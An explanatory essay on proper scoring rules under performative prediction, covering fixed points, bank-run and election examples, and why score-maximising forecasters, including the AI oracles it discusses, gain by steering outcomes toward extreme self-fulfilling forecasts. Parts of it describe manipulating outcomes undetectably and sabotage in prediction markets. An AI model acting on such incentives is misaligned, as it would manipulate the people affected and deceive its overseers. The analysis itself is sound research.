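# Why proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for choosing the most extreme self-fulfilling prophecy

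## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the actual outcome. The score may be used to pay forecasters, rank them or train a machine-learning model. Statisticians have worked out which formulas give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe, but their results nearly always assume that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. That assumption is safe for tomorrow's rain but not for elections, share prices or bank deposits, where people read the forecast and act on it. In such cases, several quite different forecasts may each come true if announced, and a forecaster who wants a high score can have a reason to prefer one of them to the others.

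AI researchers took up the problem because of a proposal to build "oracles", AI systems that answer questions about the world but pursue no goals of their own. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that a scoring rule could serve as an oracle's training objective, and that an oracle's forecasts of share prices might well move those prices. The same mathematics applies to human forecasters.

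### Scoring rules and honesty

Let p be the announced probabilities, one for each outcome, and let S(p, i) be the forecaster's score when outcome i occurs. With only two outcomes, such as a bank run or no bank run, p is just the probability of the first. The forecaster doesn't know the outcome in advance, so they care about the expected score. Let S(p, q) be the expected score from announcing p when the true probabilities are q.

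The logarithmic score is S(p, i) = log p_i, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome i that occurred. The score is never positive, but this doesn't matter because adding a constant to every payment doesn't change the forecaster's incentives. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers already train large language models with the negative of this score, called cross-entropy loss.

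If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and announces 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.611. If she announces 0.9 instead, she scores a little higher when it rains but much lower when it stays dry, so her expected score falls to −0.765. Announcing 0.6 also lowers it, to −0.632. Her expected score from announcing p is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which has slope 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p). The slope is zero only at p = 0.7, and this point is the maximum because the curve bends downwards everywhere. The same calculation shows that, whatever her belief, she maximizes her expected score by announcing it.

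A scoring rule is strictly proper if S(q, q) is greater than S(p, q) for every q and every p different from q, where S(p, q) is the score a forecaster expects if she believes q and announces p. Announcing exactly what she believes is then better than any alternative. If the rule only guarantees that honesty does at least as well as the alternatives, it is proper but not strictly proper. A flat fee for any forecast is proper in this weaker sense, but useless because it gives her no reason to be honest. The obvious-looking rule of paying her p_i, the probability she gave to what happened, is not proper even in the weaker sense. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and announces p, she expects 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises with p, so her best move is to announce that rain is certain.

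The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the quadratic score, S(p, i) = 2p_i minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is a rescaled version of the Brier score used in weather forecasting. A forecaster who honestly reports the 0.7 chance of rain scores 0.58 on average, while one who exaggerates it to 0.9 scores 0.50. Unlike the logarithmic score, the quadratic score keeps the penalty finite when an event the forecaster called impossible happens.

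*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the first general description of proper scoring rules, for finitely many outcomes, to McCarthy in 1956, and their spread through meteorology, economics and psychology to the 1970s. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the usual reason for wanting such rules, which is that they encourage a forecaster to assess carefully and report honestly. However, the definition compares different announcements p against a fixed q, so it doesn't cover cases where q changes with p.

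### The newspaper and the bank

Oesterheld and colleagues supply a small example in which q does move. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the paper and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability depends on the announcement. In the example it becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The function f is called the reaction function, and a forecast is performative if f is not flat. Machine learning got the term "performative" largely from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020). Strictly speaking, f(p) in the model of Oesterheld and colleagues is the probability the forecaster herself assigns after announcing p, which is effectively the true probability if she understands the depositors well. The forecaster knows f, but the designer of the scoring rule does not.

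| Announced probability p | Resulting probability f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

If the forecaster announces 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the three brackets is zero, so the correction is zero and the announcement is exactly right. At 0.3 the brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, their product is 0.036, and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246. Announcing 0.3 therefore calms depositors enough to bring the true probability below 0.3. This is the largest miss between 0.1 and 0.9, so any announcement in that range is within 0.054 of the true probability.

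A forecast p with f(p) = p is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for performative forecasts, because the risk a reader faces after seeing such a forecast is exactly the risk it states, so he can rely on it. They also use "self-fulfilling" as a synonym for "fixed point", but it is better to distinguish the two here. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point but not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the sun would rise whatever the forecast. A fixed point is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if a different forecast would have led to a different outcome, as it would at the bank, where an announcement of 0.1 leaves depositors mostly calm and an announcement of 0.9 leads them to withdraw their money.

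A performative forecast can be best in two senses. It is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome counts, so it maximises S(p, f(p)). It is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the probabilities it produces, with those probabilities held fixed. For example, announcing 0.6 makes the probability of a run 0.6. Against that fixed probability, a strictly proper rule gives 0.6 a higher expected score than any other forecast, so 0.6 is stable. Announcing 0.3 makes the probability 0.246, against which a forecast of 0.246 would score better, so 0.3 is not stable. Under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable forecasts are therefore exactly the fixed points.

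The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* states that a stable model need not be optimal, nor an optimal model stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, which has the same main title, explains this by distinguishing two ways of doing well: learning, which means fitting the probabilities as they currently stand, and steering, which means shifting them to where a good score is easier to get. The stability test holds the probabilities fixed and so excludes steering, whereas the optimality test fully includes it. All three fixed points at the bank pass the stability test, but they do not all earn the same score.

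A forecast of 0.6 is performatively stable because it matches the probabilities it produces, but repeated correction won't lead to 0.6 from any other starting point. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.3, sees that this would make the true figure 0.246, corrects its forecast to 0.246, and continues in the same way. Its forecasts run 0.3, 0.246, 0.195, 0.155, 0.127 and so on towards 0.1. If it had started at 0.7, its forecasts would have climbed towards 0.9. Even the smallest deviation from 0.6 sends later forecasts further away from it.

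### How many fixed points there can be

With two outcomes, an accurate forecast must exist if f is continuous. The graph of f fits in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Because f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and every point where they meet is a fixed point. At the bank, f starts 0.081 above the diagonal and ends 0.054 below it. For three or more outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: a continuous function that maps every list of probabilities for these outcomes to another such list must map at least one list to itself.

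If f has a jump, an accurate forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist. Suppose the central bank promises to cover all deposits whenever the newspaper puts the risk of a run at 0.5 or more, and that the chance of a run is 0.2 with the promise and 0.8 without it. Any forecast below 0.5 then makes the chance of a run 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or more makes it 0.2, so no forecast is accurate.

The number of fixed points depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio between a change in the resulting probability and the change in the forecast that caused it. A constant of 0.5, for example, means that moving the forecast by ten percentage points never moves the resulting probability by more than five. If the constant is below 1, there cannot be two fixed points, because moving the forecast from one to the other would change the resulting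 probability by the same amount, when it must change by less. Banach's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of outcomes and guarantees that a fixed point exists.

When there are several fixed points, the outcome probabilities must somewhere change at least as fast as the forecast. If there are only two possible outcomes, they must also change in the same direction as the forecast. In the bank example, this happens in the middle of the range, where raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of a run from 0.476 to 0.6. The effect is strongest near 0.53, where each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about 1.25 points to the actual probability. Most published forecasts surely have far less influence than this.

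When forecasts are self-defeating, the forecaster never has several accurate ones to choose from. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic predictions as an example. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. When the outcome falls as the forecast rises, the graph of f can cross the upward-sloping diagonal only once, so at most one forecast is accurate. The economist Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. He gives bank runs as the typical event for trackers and traffic jams for hermits. An event can have several accurate forecasts only if the crowd takes the forecast seriously and behaves, on the whole, like trackers.

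### The debate in the social sciences

Social scientists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes well before anyone connected the problem with scoring rules. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast published with authority would change the economic activity it described. Allowing for the reaction in advance seemed futile. As Grunberg and Modigliani later recalled in *Reflexive Prediction*, people would react to the corrected forecast too, which would call for another correction, and so on without end.

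The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose example was also a bank. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which flourished until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money and so made it insolvent. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions about its return. His definition is narrower than the one used above, since it requires the prophecy to begin as "a false definition of the situation" which then makes itself true. This suited his main subject, racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions because they considered them strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little work other than strikebreaking. Merton discussed the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy"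 that destroys itself, only in a footnote.

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied price forecasts, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from a public one, which people can react to. Both papers used Brouwer's theorem to show that if the reaction is continuous and the predicted quantity is bounded, some public prediction comes true even after people react to it. The endless series of corrections is then no obstacle in principle, because a forecaster who knows the reaction function can go straight to a fixed point.

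The reaction function is hard to know. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model needs to know every equation of the market, including one for how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and so might never find the correct prediction even though it exists. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* contends that Simon's appeal to Brouwer's theorem is misplaced and that the real burden of his proof is not mathematical. The objection has some merit, because continuity is an assumption about how people behave. It is reasonable for thousands of depositors who each panic at a slightly different forecast, but not for a central bank with a fixed trigger. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests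 on a very narrow class of data.

More recent work avoids the need for the continuity condition by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that learning algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that are accurate on average and pass a chosen list of finer tests, however abruptly people react. For example, with the central bank's trigger at 0.5, the newspaper could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.499 and 0.5. Runs would then follow half the time, within 0.001 of either forecast, although neither announcement is accurate on its own. Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass every test of this sort and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

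Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a correct public forecast exists. They did not ask which one a forecaster would choose if there were several, and their forecaster had no score to maximise. Heitzig (2026) writes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the problem with asking for a forecast that stays correct once announced is "not existence but multiplicity". The newspaper can correctly announce either a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent risk of a run, because whichever figure it prints becomes the actual risk.

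## Why an accurate forecast earns more when the outcome is nearly certain

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters always maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but some honest forecasts have higher expected scores than others. Suppose one forecaster works in a desert town where it rains on one day in a hundred, and another works in a town where it rains on half of all days, at random. Neither knows anything beyond these frequencies, so each announces the true probability every day, 0.01 in the desert and 0.5 in the other town. Under the quadratic score, the desert forecaster averages 0.98 and the other averages 0.5, because desert weather is easier to predict.

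Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores from different places or seasons reflect both the forecaster's skill and the predictability of the weather. This makes it harder for meteorologists to compare forecasters. It also gives a forecaster who can change how predictable the outcome is an incentive to make it more predictable.

### The honest-score curve

Let G(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p. Under the logarithmic score, an accurate forecaster receives log p_i with probability p_i, so G(p) is the sum of p_i log p_i over all outcomes. This is minus the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

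The quadratic score is 2p_i minus the sum of the squared probabilities. When the forecast is accurate, 2p_i averages to twice that sum. The subtracted sum is the same for every outcome, so the average score, G(p), is the sum of the squared probabilities.

A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, pays p_i divided by the length of the vector p, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Paying p_i alone would reward exaggeration. If the forecast is accurate, the expected payment G(p) is the sum of the squared probabilities divided by the length, which equals the length.

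For a yes-or-no event, an accurate forecaster can expect these scores:

| Probability of the event | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | −0.673 | 0.520 | 0.721 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.820 | 0.906 |
| 0.99 | −0.056 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

The three rules use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column. Each column rises towards its value at certainty, which is 0 for the logarithmic score and 1 for the other two. These rules treat the two outcomes alike, so an accurate forecast has the same expected score whether the event's probability is 0.1 or 0.9. With n outcomes, G is lowest when each has probability 1/n. The expected score is then −log n under the logarithmic rule, 1/n under the quadratic rule and 1/√n under the spherical rule.

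All three curves are nearly flat at the bottom. Under the quadratic score, an accurate forecaster gains only 0.02 if the probability moves from 0.5 to 0.6. A move from 0.6 to 0.9 is three times as large, but it gains the forecaster 0.30, which is fifteen times as much.

### A curve and its tangents

The main theorem about proper scoring rules says that G determines nearly everything else. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery gave it, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when

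S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p)

for some strictly convex function G, where g(p) is the gradient of G at p. Strictly convex means that a straight line joining any two points on the graph of G runs above the graph between them. The theorem covers all "regular" rules, a technical condition that mainly excludes infinite scores except for a forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened.

With two outcomes, the formula can be drawn as a graph, with the true probability q of rain on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis. When a forecaster announces a probability, she fixes two scores, one for rain and one for a dry day. Her expected score is a weighted average of the two, so it is a straight line when plotted against q. If she announces 0.7 under the quadratic score, she gets 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't, so her line rises from 0.02 at q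 = 0 to 0.82 at q = 1. The line meets the curve G at q = 0.7, where both equal 0.58, and lies below it everywhere else, so it is the tangent to the curve at 0.7.

Announcing 0.9 instead selects the tangent at 0.9, a steeper line that rises from −0.62 to 0.98. If the true probability is 0.7, her expected score on that line is only 0.50. A forecaster who cannot affect the weather cannot change q. For any given q, the tangent at q is the highest line at that point, so her best choice is to announce q honestly.

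With three or more outcomes, the curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface and the tangent line becomes a flat surface touching it. Where G has a kink, several lines touch it from below without crossing it. The slope of each such line is a subgradient, and the designer of the rule can use any subgradient as g at that point.

The theorem also works in reverse. A designer can draw any strictly convex curve, read the payments off its tangents and obtain a strictly proper rule. McCarthy asserted in 1956 that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve". According to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), he omitted the proofs and remarked only that the derivative had to be taken in a suitably general sense. Savage published his version in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous.

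The upward bend follows from propriety alone. A forecaster who announces 0.6 expects to score less than G(0.3) when the true probability is 0.3, and less than G(0.9) when it is 0.9, because an honest report would have a higher expected score in both cases. Her expected score from announcing 0.6 is a straight line in q, and 0.6 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, so the average of those two scores is her expected score when the true probability is 0.6, which is G(0.6). Hence G(0.6) must be less than the average of G(0.3) and G(0.9).

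Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.40 when the true probability is 0.3 and 0.64 when it is 0.9. The average is 0.52, compared with 0.70 for honest forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the same argument for any two beliefs and any weights. They treat scores as penalties, so their curve is a mirror image of this one and bends downwards.

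If the curve has a straight stretch, all the forecasts along it share a tangent, so they receive the same score whichever outcome occurs. The zero-one score, for example, is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its G is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V with its point at 0.5. The rule is proper, but a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 has the same expected score if they announce 0.6.

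### Accuracy and predictability

The drawing also separates two reasons for a high score. For a true probability q and an announcement p, the expected score is the height of the curve at q minus the gap between the curve and the tangent below it:

S(p, q) = G(q) − d(p, q).

Under a strictly proper rule, the gap d(p, q), known as a Bregman divergence, is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) derives this split by adding and subtracting G(q) in the tangent formula. G(q) measures how predictable the outcome is, and d(p, q) penalizes errors in the forecast probabilities.

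For the logarithmic score, S(p, q) is the sum of q_i log p_i. Write log p_i as log q_i minus log(q_i/p_i), and the sum separates into two:

S(p, q) = Σ q_i log q_i − Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i).

The first sum is minus the entropy of q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly p approximates q. If the chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster announces 0.9, the first sum is −0.611 and the divergence is 0.154. Subtracting the divergence gives a total of −0.765.

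For the quadratic score, completing the square gives

S(p, q) = Σ q_i² − Σ (p_i − q_i)².

Under the quadratic score, the penalty is the squared distance between the announced and true probabilities. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecaster announces 0.9, the expected score is 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50. Swapping the two values leaves the quadratic penalty at 0.08 but lowers the logarithmic penalty from 0.154 to 0.116. Under the spherical score, S(p, q) is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q, so for a given q the penalty grows with that angle.

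If the forecaster cannot affect q, her announcement cannot change G(q). G(q) may be high in the desert and low elsewhere, but the most she can do is reduce the penalty to zero by forecasting honestly.

If the outcome responds to the announcement, q becomes f(p) and the forecaster's expected score is G(f(p)) − d(p, f(p)). Both terms depend on what she announces. She wants the penalty d to be small, but she also wants G(f(p)) to be high, and she may accept some inaccuracy to raise it. At any fixed point, where f(p) = p, the penalty is zero and her expected score is G(p).

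Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found in theory and in numerical work that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world through their predictions. Similarly, according to *Performative Power* (2022), a firm that predicts how people will behave can lower its loss by steering them "towards more predictable behavior".

### Paying for knowledge

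The upward bend rewards a forecaster for becoming informed. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The analyst can do some research first, at her own expense. The investor wants her forecast to be both honest and informed, but a rule that paid the same for every honest forecast would give her no reason to do the research.

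A strictly convex G gives the analyst an incentive to do research. The beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present belief. If she expected the research to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. Because G curves upwards, its average over those later beliefs exceeds its value at her present one, so informative research raises her expected score, before she subtracts its cost. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states as a lemma that, under any strictly proper rule, the better informed of two people who started from the same beliefs can expect the higher score.

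How much a forecaster earns from more research depends on the shape of the curve. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies an expert who can keep paying to flip a coin to refine her estimate of its bias. Under every proper rule, she maximizes her expected score by reporting her estimate truthfully, but how many times she flips the coin depends on the rule. According to *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), the quadratic and logarithmic scores are each best for encouraging research in some settings.

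If every payment must lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst doesn't mind risk, the strongest incentive to do research comes from a V-shaped curve with its point at her initial belief, as Liu and Saona report from earlier work. When that belief is 0.5, the zero-one score produces this curve. Research that will move her to either 0.9 or 0.1 then raises her expected payment by 0.4, compared with 0.16 under a quadratic score scaled to the same range. The drawback is that the V-shaped rule gives her no reason to report 0.9 rather than 0.6.

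These calculations all assume that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst also cares about risk. An investor pays her 100[1 − (r − x)²], another rescaled quadratic score, where r is the chance of success she reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If she believes the chance is 0.75 and reports it, she gets 93.75 or 43.75, for an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 for certain, and she will do this if she dislikes risk enough. For one standard model of risk aversion, Liu and Saona show that the investor can restore honesty by redesigning the payments, provided he knows how cautious she is. A version of the curve-and-tangent theorem still holds there.

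### Knowledge and control

But the analyst can also raise her expected score without learning anything. Suppose she thinks the project has a 0.6 chance of success and is indifferent to risk. An honest forecast gives her an expected quadratic score of 0.52, and she has two ways to do better.

She could do research that will leave her believing the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. For these beliefs to average 0.6, she must have a five in eight chance of ending at 0.9 and a three in eight chance of 0.1. An honest forecast earns an expected score of 0.82 in either case.

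Or she could publish a forecast of 0.9. Suppose customers and lenders read it, gain confidence and sign up, which raises the project's chance of success to 0.9. Her forecast is then accurate and earns 0.82 as well.

| | No research, no influence | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected quadratic score | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
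| Expected logarithmic score | −0.673 | −0.325 | −0.325 |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering by first grading a new prediction against the old probabilities, then adding the effect of the shift in probabilities. The published forecast of 0.9 earns only 0.34 when graded against the original 0.6, less than the 0.52 she would have got for saying 0.6. The change in the project's prospects then adds 0.48, so all of her gain comes from steering.

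The analyst receives 0.98 with probability 0.9 and −0.62 with probability 0.1 whether she does research or uses influence, so an investor couldn't tell which she had done from her scores alone, even with a long list of them.

The investor could learn more by counting successes. Such projects succeed 60 per cent of the time when the analyst only does research and 90 per cent when she uses her influence, so he would notice the difference if he knew what the rate would have been without her. However, she could also raise the probability of success to 0.9 for five projects in every eight and hold it down to 0.1 for the other three, which would keep the overall rate at 60 per cent. Her forecasts and results would then look exactly like those of an analyst who had done the research, and no statistic computed from them could distinguish the two. The investor would have to find out what happens to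 projects when nobody hears the forecast.

A forecaster might plausibly hold a project back. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) observe that a company's internal prediction market, where employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully, may reward sabotage. In that case employees influence the outcome through their actions, and the forecast itself need not persuade anyone.

Skill scores, which meteorologists devised for comparisons like the one between the desert and the rainy town, don't solve the problem either. A skill score divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. With a fixed reference forecast of 0.6, the analyst scores 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63, for the research. The analyst scores 0.18/0.36, or 0.5, for the influence, despite having discovered nothing. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores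 are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so they may also weaken the incentive to be honest.

Adding a payment that depends only on the outcome, not on the forecast, changes what the analyst gains from influence but not what she gains from research. Waghmare and Ziegel follow the usual practice of treating two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only by such a payment. Suppose the investor adds a bonus of 1 whenever the project succeeds. The bonus doesn't affect which forecast is best when the analyst has no influence. It also leaves the value of research at 0.30, because research doesn't change how often projects succeed. But raising the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 now gains her 0.60, since she collects the bonus more often. If the investor instead paid a bonus of 2 for failure, the same influence would cost her 0.30.

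## Which fixed point scores best

An accurate forecast p earns G(p) on average, so ranking the fixed points only means comparing the height of the honest-score curve at each of them. At the bank's three fixed points, the expected scores are:

| Fixed point | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.325 |

Under the quadratic score, the forecaster's expected score is 0.30 lower if she announces 0.6 than if she announces 0.1 or 0.9. She is indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, although the bank will probably survive if she announces 0.1 and probably fail if she announces 0.9. Neither formula accounts for how a run affects depositors.

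The two fixed points tie only because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.5. If depositors were slightly more nervous and the upper fixed point rose to 0.91, she would score 0.836 there and would do best by helping to cause the run. If it were at 0.89, she would score only 0.804 there and would do best by keeping everyone calm.

### Two outcomes

A similar result holds for every strictly proper rule. If p is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, then either every higher fixed point scores higher than p, or every lower one does, or both.

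To see why, recall that announcing p fixes two scores, one for a run and one for no run. Suppose the score for a run is at least as high as the other, and let p′ be a higher fixed point. If the forecaster announced p while the true probability was p′, the better-paid outcome would be more likely than p implies, so her expected score would be at least G(p). Honestly announcing p′ would earn her even more, because the rule is strictly proper. In symbols,

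G(p′) > S(p, p′) ≥ S(p, p) = G(p).

If the score for no run is at least as high, the same argument works for every lower fixed point.

At the bank, a forecaster who announces 0.6 under the quadratic score gets 0.68 if there is a run and 0.28 if there isn't. The expected score is 0.52 if the true probability of a run is 0.6, and 0.64 if it is 0.9. Announcing 0.9 when the true probability is 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.82. So 0.9 has a higher expected score than 0.6, but this argument doesn't settle how 0.1 compares with 0.6.

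With two outcomes, the best fixed point is therefore either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the convexity of G.

However, an extreme fixed point can score badly. If the fixed points were 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, their quadratic scores would be 0.52, 0.68 and 0.82, so the lowest fixed point would score worse than the middle one despite being at an extreme.

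The logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores treat the two outcomes alike, so G(p) = G(1 − p). Under any such rule, a fixed point further from 0.5 always scores higher than one closer to it.

For example, 0.6 is a weighted average of 0.9 and its mirror image 0.1, with weights of 5/8 and 3/8. Because G is strictly convex, G(0.6) is less than the same weighted average of G(0.9) and G(0.1). G(0.9) and G(0.1) are equal, so G(0.6) is less than G(0.9). The argument doesn't require 0.1 to be a fixed point, and it works for any p that is closer to 0.5 than p′ is.

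With two outcomes, entropy falls as the probability moves away from 0.5. Under an even-handed rule, the forecaster therefore always scores highest at the fixed point with the lowest entropy.

Other strictly proper rules rank the fixed points differently. Suppose the designer uses the curve G(p) = p², where p is the probability of a run. The tangents to this curve give the forecaster's payments, which are 2p − p² if there is a run and −p² if there isn't. The curve is strictly convex, so she would still report her belief honestly if depositors ignored her. But the curve rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so she always expects to earn more at a fixed point where a run is more likely.

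| Fixed point | G = p² | G = (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The curve G(p) = (1 − p)² reverses the ranking, so the forecaster always scores higher when a run is less likely. Both rules are half the quadratic score plus an adjustment that depends only on whether a run happens. The rule with G = p² adds 0.5 if there is a run and subtracts 0.5 if there isn't, and the other rule does the opposite.

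Under G = p², the forecaster may choose the fixed point with the less predictable outcome. If the bank's only fixed points were 0.02 and 0.6, she would score 0.0004 by announcing 0.02 and 0.36 by announcing 0.6. She would choose 0.6, although a run is very unlikely at 0.02 and the outcome is far more uncertain at 0.6.

### Three or more outcomes

When there are more than two outcomes, the extreme fixed points can no longer be identified as the highest and lowest. With three outcomes, each forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one outcome. If a rubber band were stretched around all the fixed points, the extreme ones would be at its corners. Any other fixed point lies inside the band or along one of its straight edges, so it is a weighted average of other fixed points.

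Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper rule, the best fixed point is an extreme one. Suppose a fixed point p is a weighted average of other fixed points p₁, …, p_k, with weights c₁, …, c_k that add up to 1. Because G is strictly convex,

G(p) < c₁G(p₁) + … + c_kG(p_k).

An average can't exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one of the other fixed points must score higher than p.

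Consider an election with three candidates, A, B and C, in which many voters like to back a winner. A newspaper's forecast might be accurate if it gave A, B and C chances of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) or (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The third forecast is the average of the other two, so it can't score best under any strictly proper rule. Its expected quadratic score is 0.415, compared with 0.66 for each of the others. A forecaster who wanted a high score would turn a close race into a lopsided one, but would be indifferent between favouring A and favouring B.

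The incentive is greatest when the public believes whatever the newspaper prints and behaves accordingly. Then f(p) = p for every p, so every forecast is a fixed point. The only extreme ones are the corners of the triangle, where one candidate is certain to win. If the scoring rule treats the candidates symmetrically, all the corners earn the same score, so the forecaster could pick the winner at random.

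The theorem rules out fixed points that are averages of others, but it doesn't rank the extreme ones, whose order depends on the scoring rule. With two outcomes, at most two fixed points are extreme, but with three or more, any number can be.

### Extreme, predictable and nearly certain

The theorem does not imply that the forecaster picks the fixed point with the lowest entropy, or the one where some outcome comes closest to certainty.

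Whether a fixed point is extreme depends only on where the other fixed points lie. If the bank's only fixed points were 0.45 and 0.55, both would be extreme, although a run would be nearly a coin toss at either. If its only fixed point were 0.5, that point would be extreme and also have the greatest possible entropy. The theorem therefore limits which fixed points can be best, but it does not guarantee that the outcome will be predictable at the best one.

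The claim about entropy has a different problem, because entropy can be measured in many ways. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, follow earlier statisticians in giving each scoring rule its own entropy, defined as −S(p, p), or −G(p). On that definition, the forecaster always picks the fixed point with the lowest entropy, but only because the lowest entropy is by definition the highest expected score. The claim is informative only if the measure of entropy is chosen independently of the scoring rule.

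If the measure is Shannon entropy, the claim is true of the logarithmic score, because G for that score is minus the Shannon entropy. The claim can be false of the quadratic score when there are three outcomes. Suppose the election has only two accurate forecasts. In the first, C's supporters have given up on C, and the probabilities for A, B and C are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). In the second, A is a clear favourite, and the probabilities are (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). Both forecasts are extreme, because neither is an average of the other.

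| | Two-horse race | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.777 | −0.819 |
| Quadratic score | 0.481 | 0.535 |
| Spherical score | 0.693 | 0.731 |

A forecaster scored with the logarithmic rule would choose the fixed point where only two outcomes have a real chance, while one scored with the quadratic or spherical rule would choose the fixed point where one outcome is clearly the most likely. All three rules are strictly proper and treat all outcomes alike.

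The disagreement arises because the scores measure uncertainty differently. Shannon entropy can be added up in stages. In the two-horse race, the question of whether C wins is almost settled and contributes 0.098, and the 98 per cent chance of a coin toss between A and B contributes 0.679. With a clear favourite, the question of whether A wins contributes 0.611, and the 30 per cent chance of a coin toss between B and C contributes 0.208. The totals are 0.777 and 0.819, so almost eliminating C reduces the entropy slightly more than making A the favourite does.

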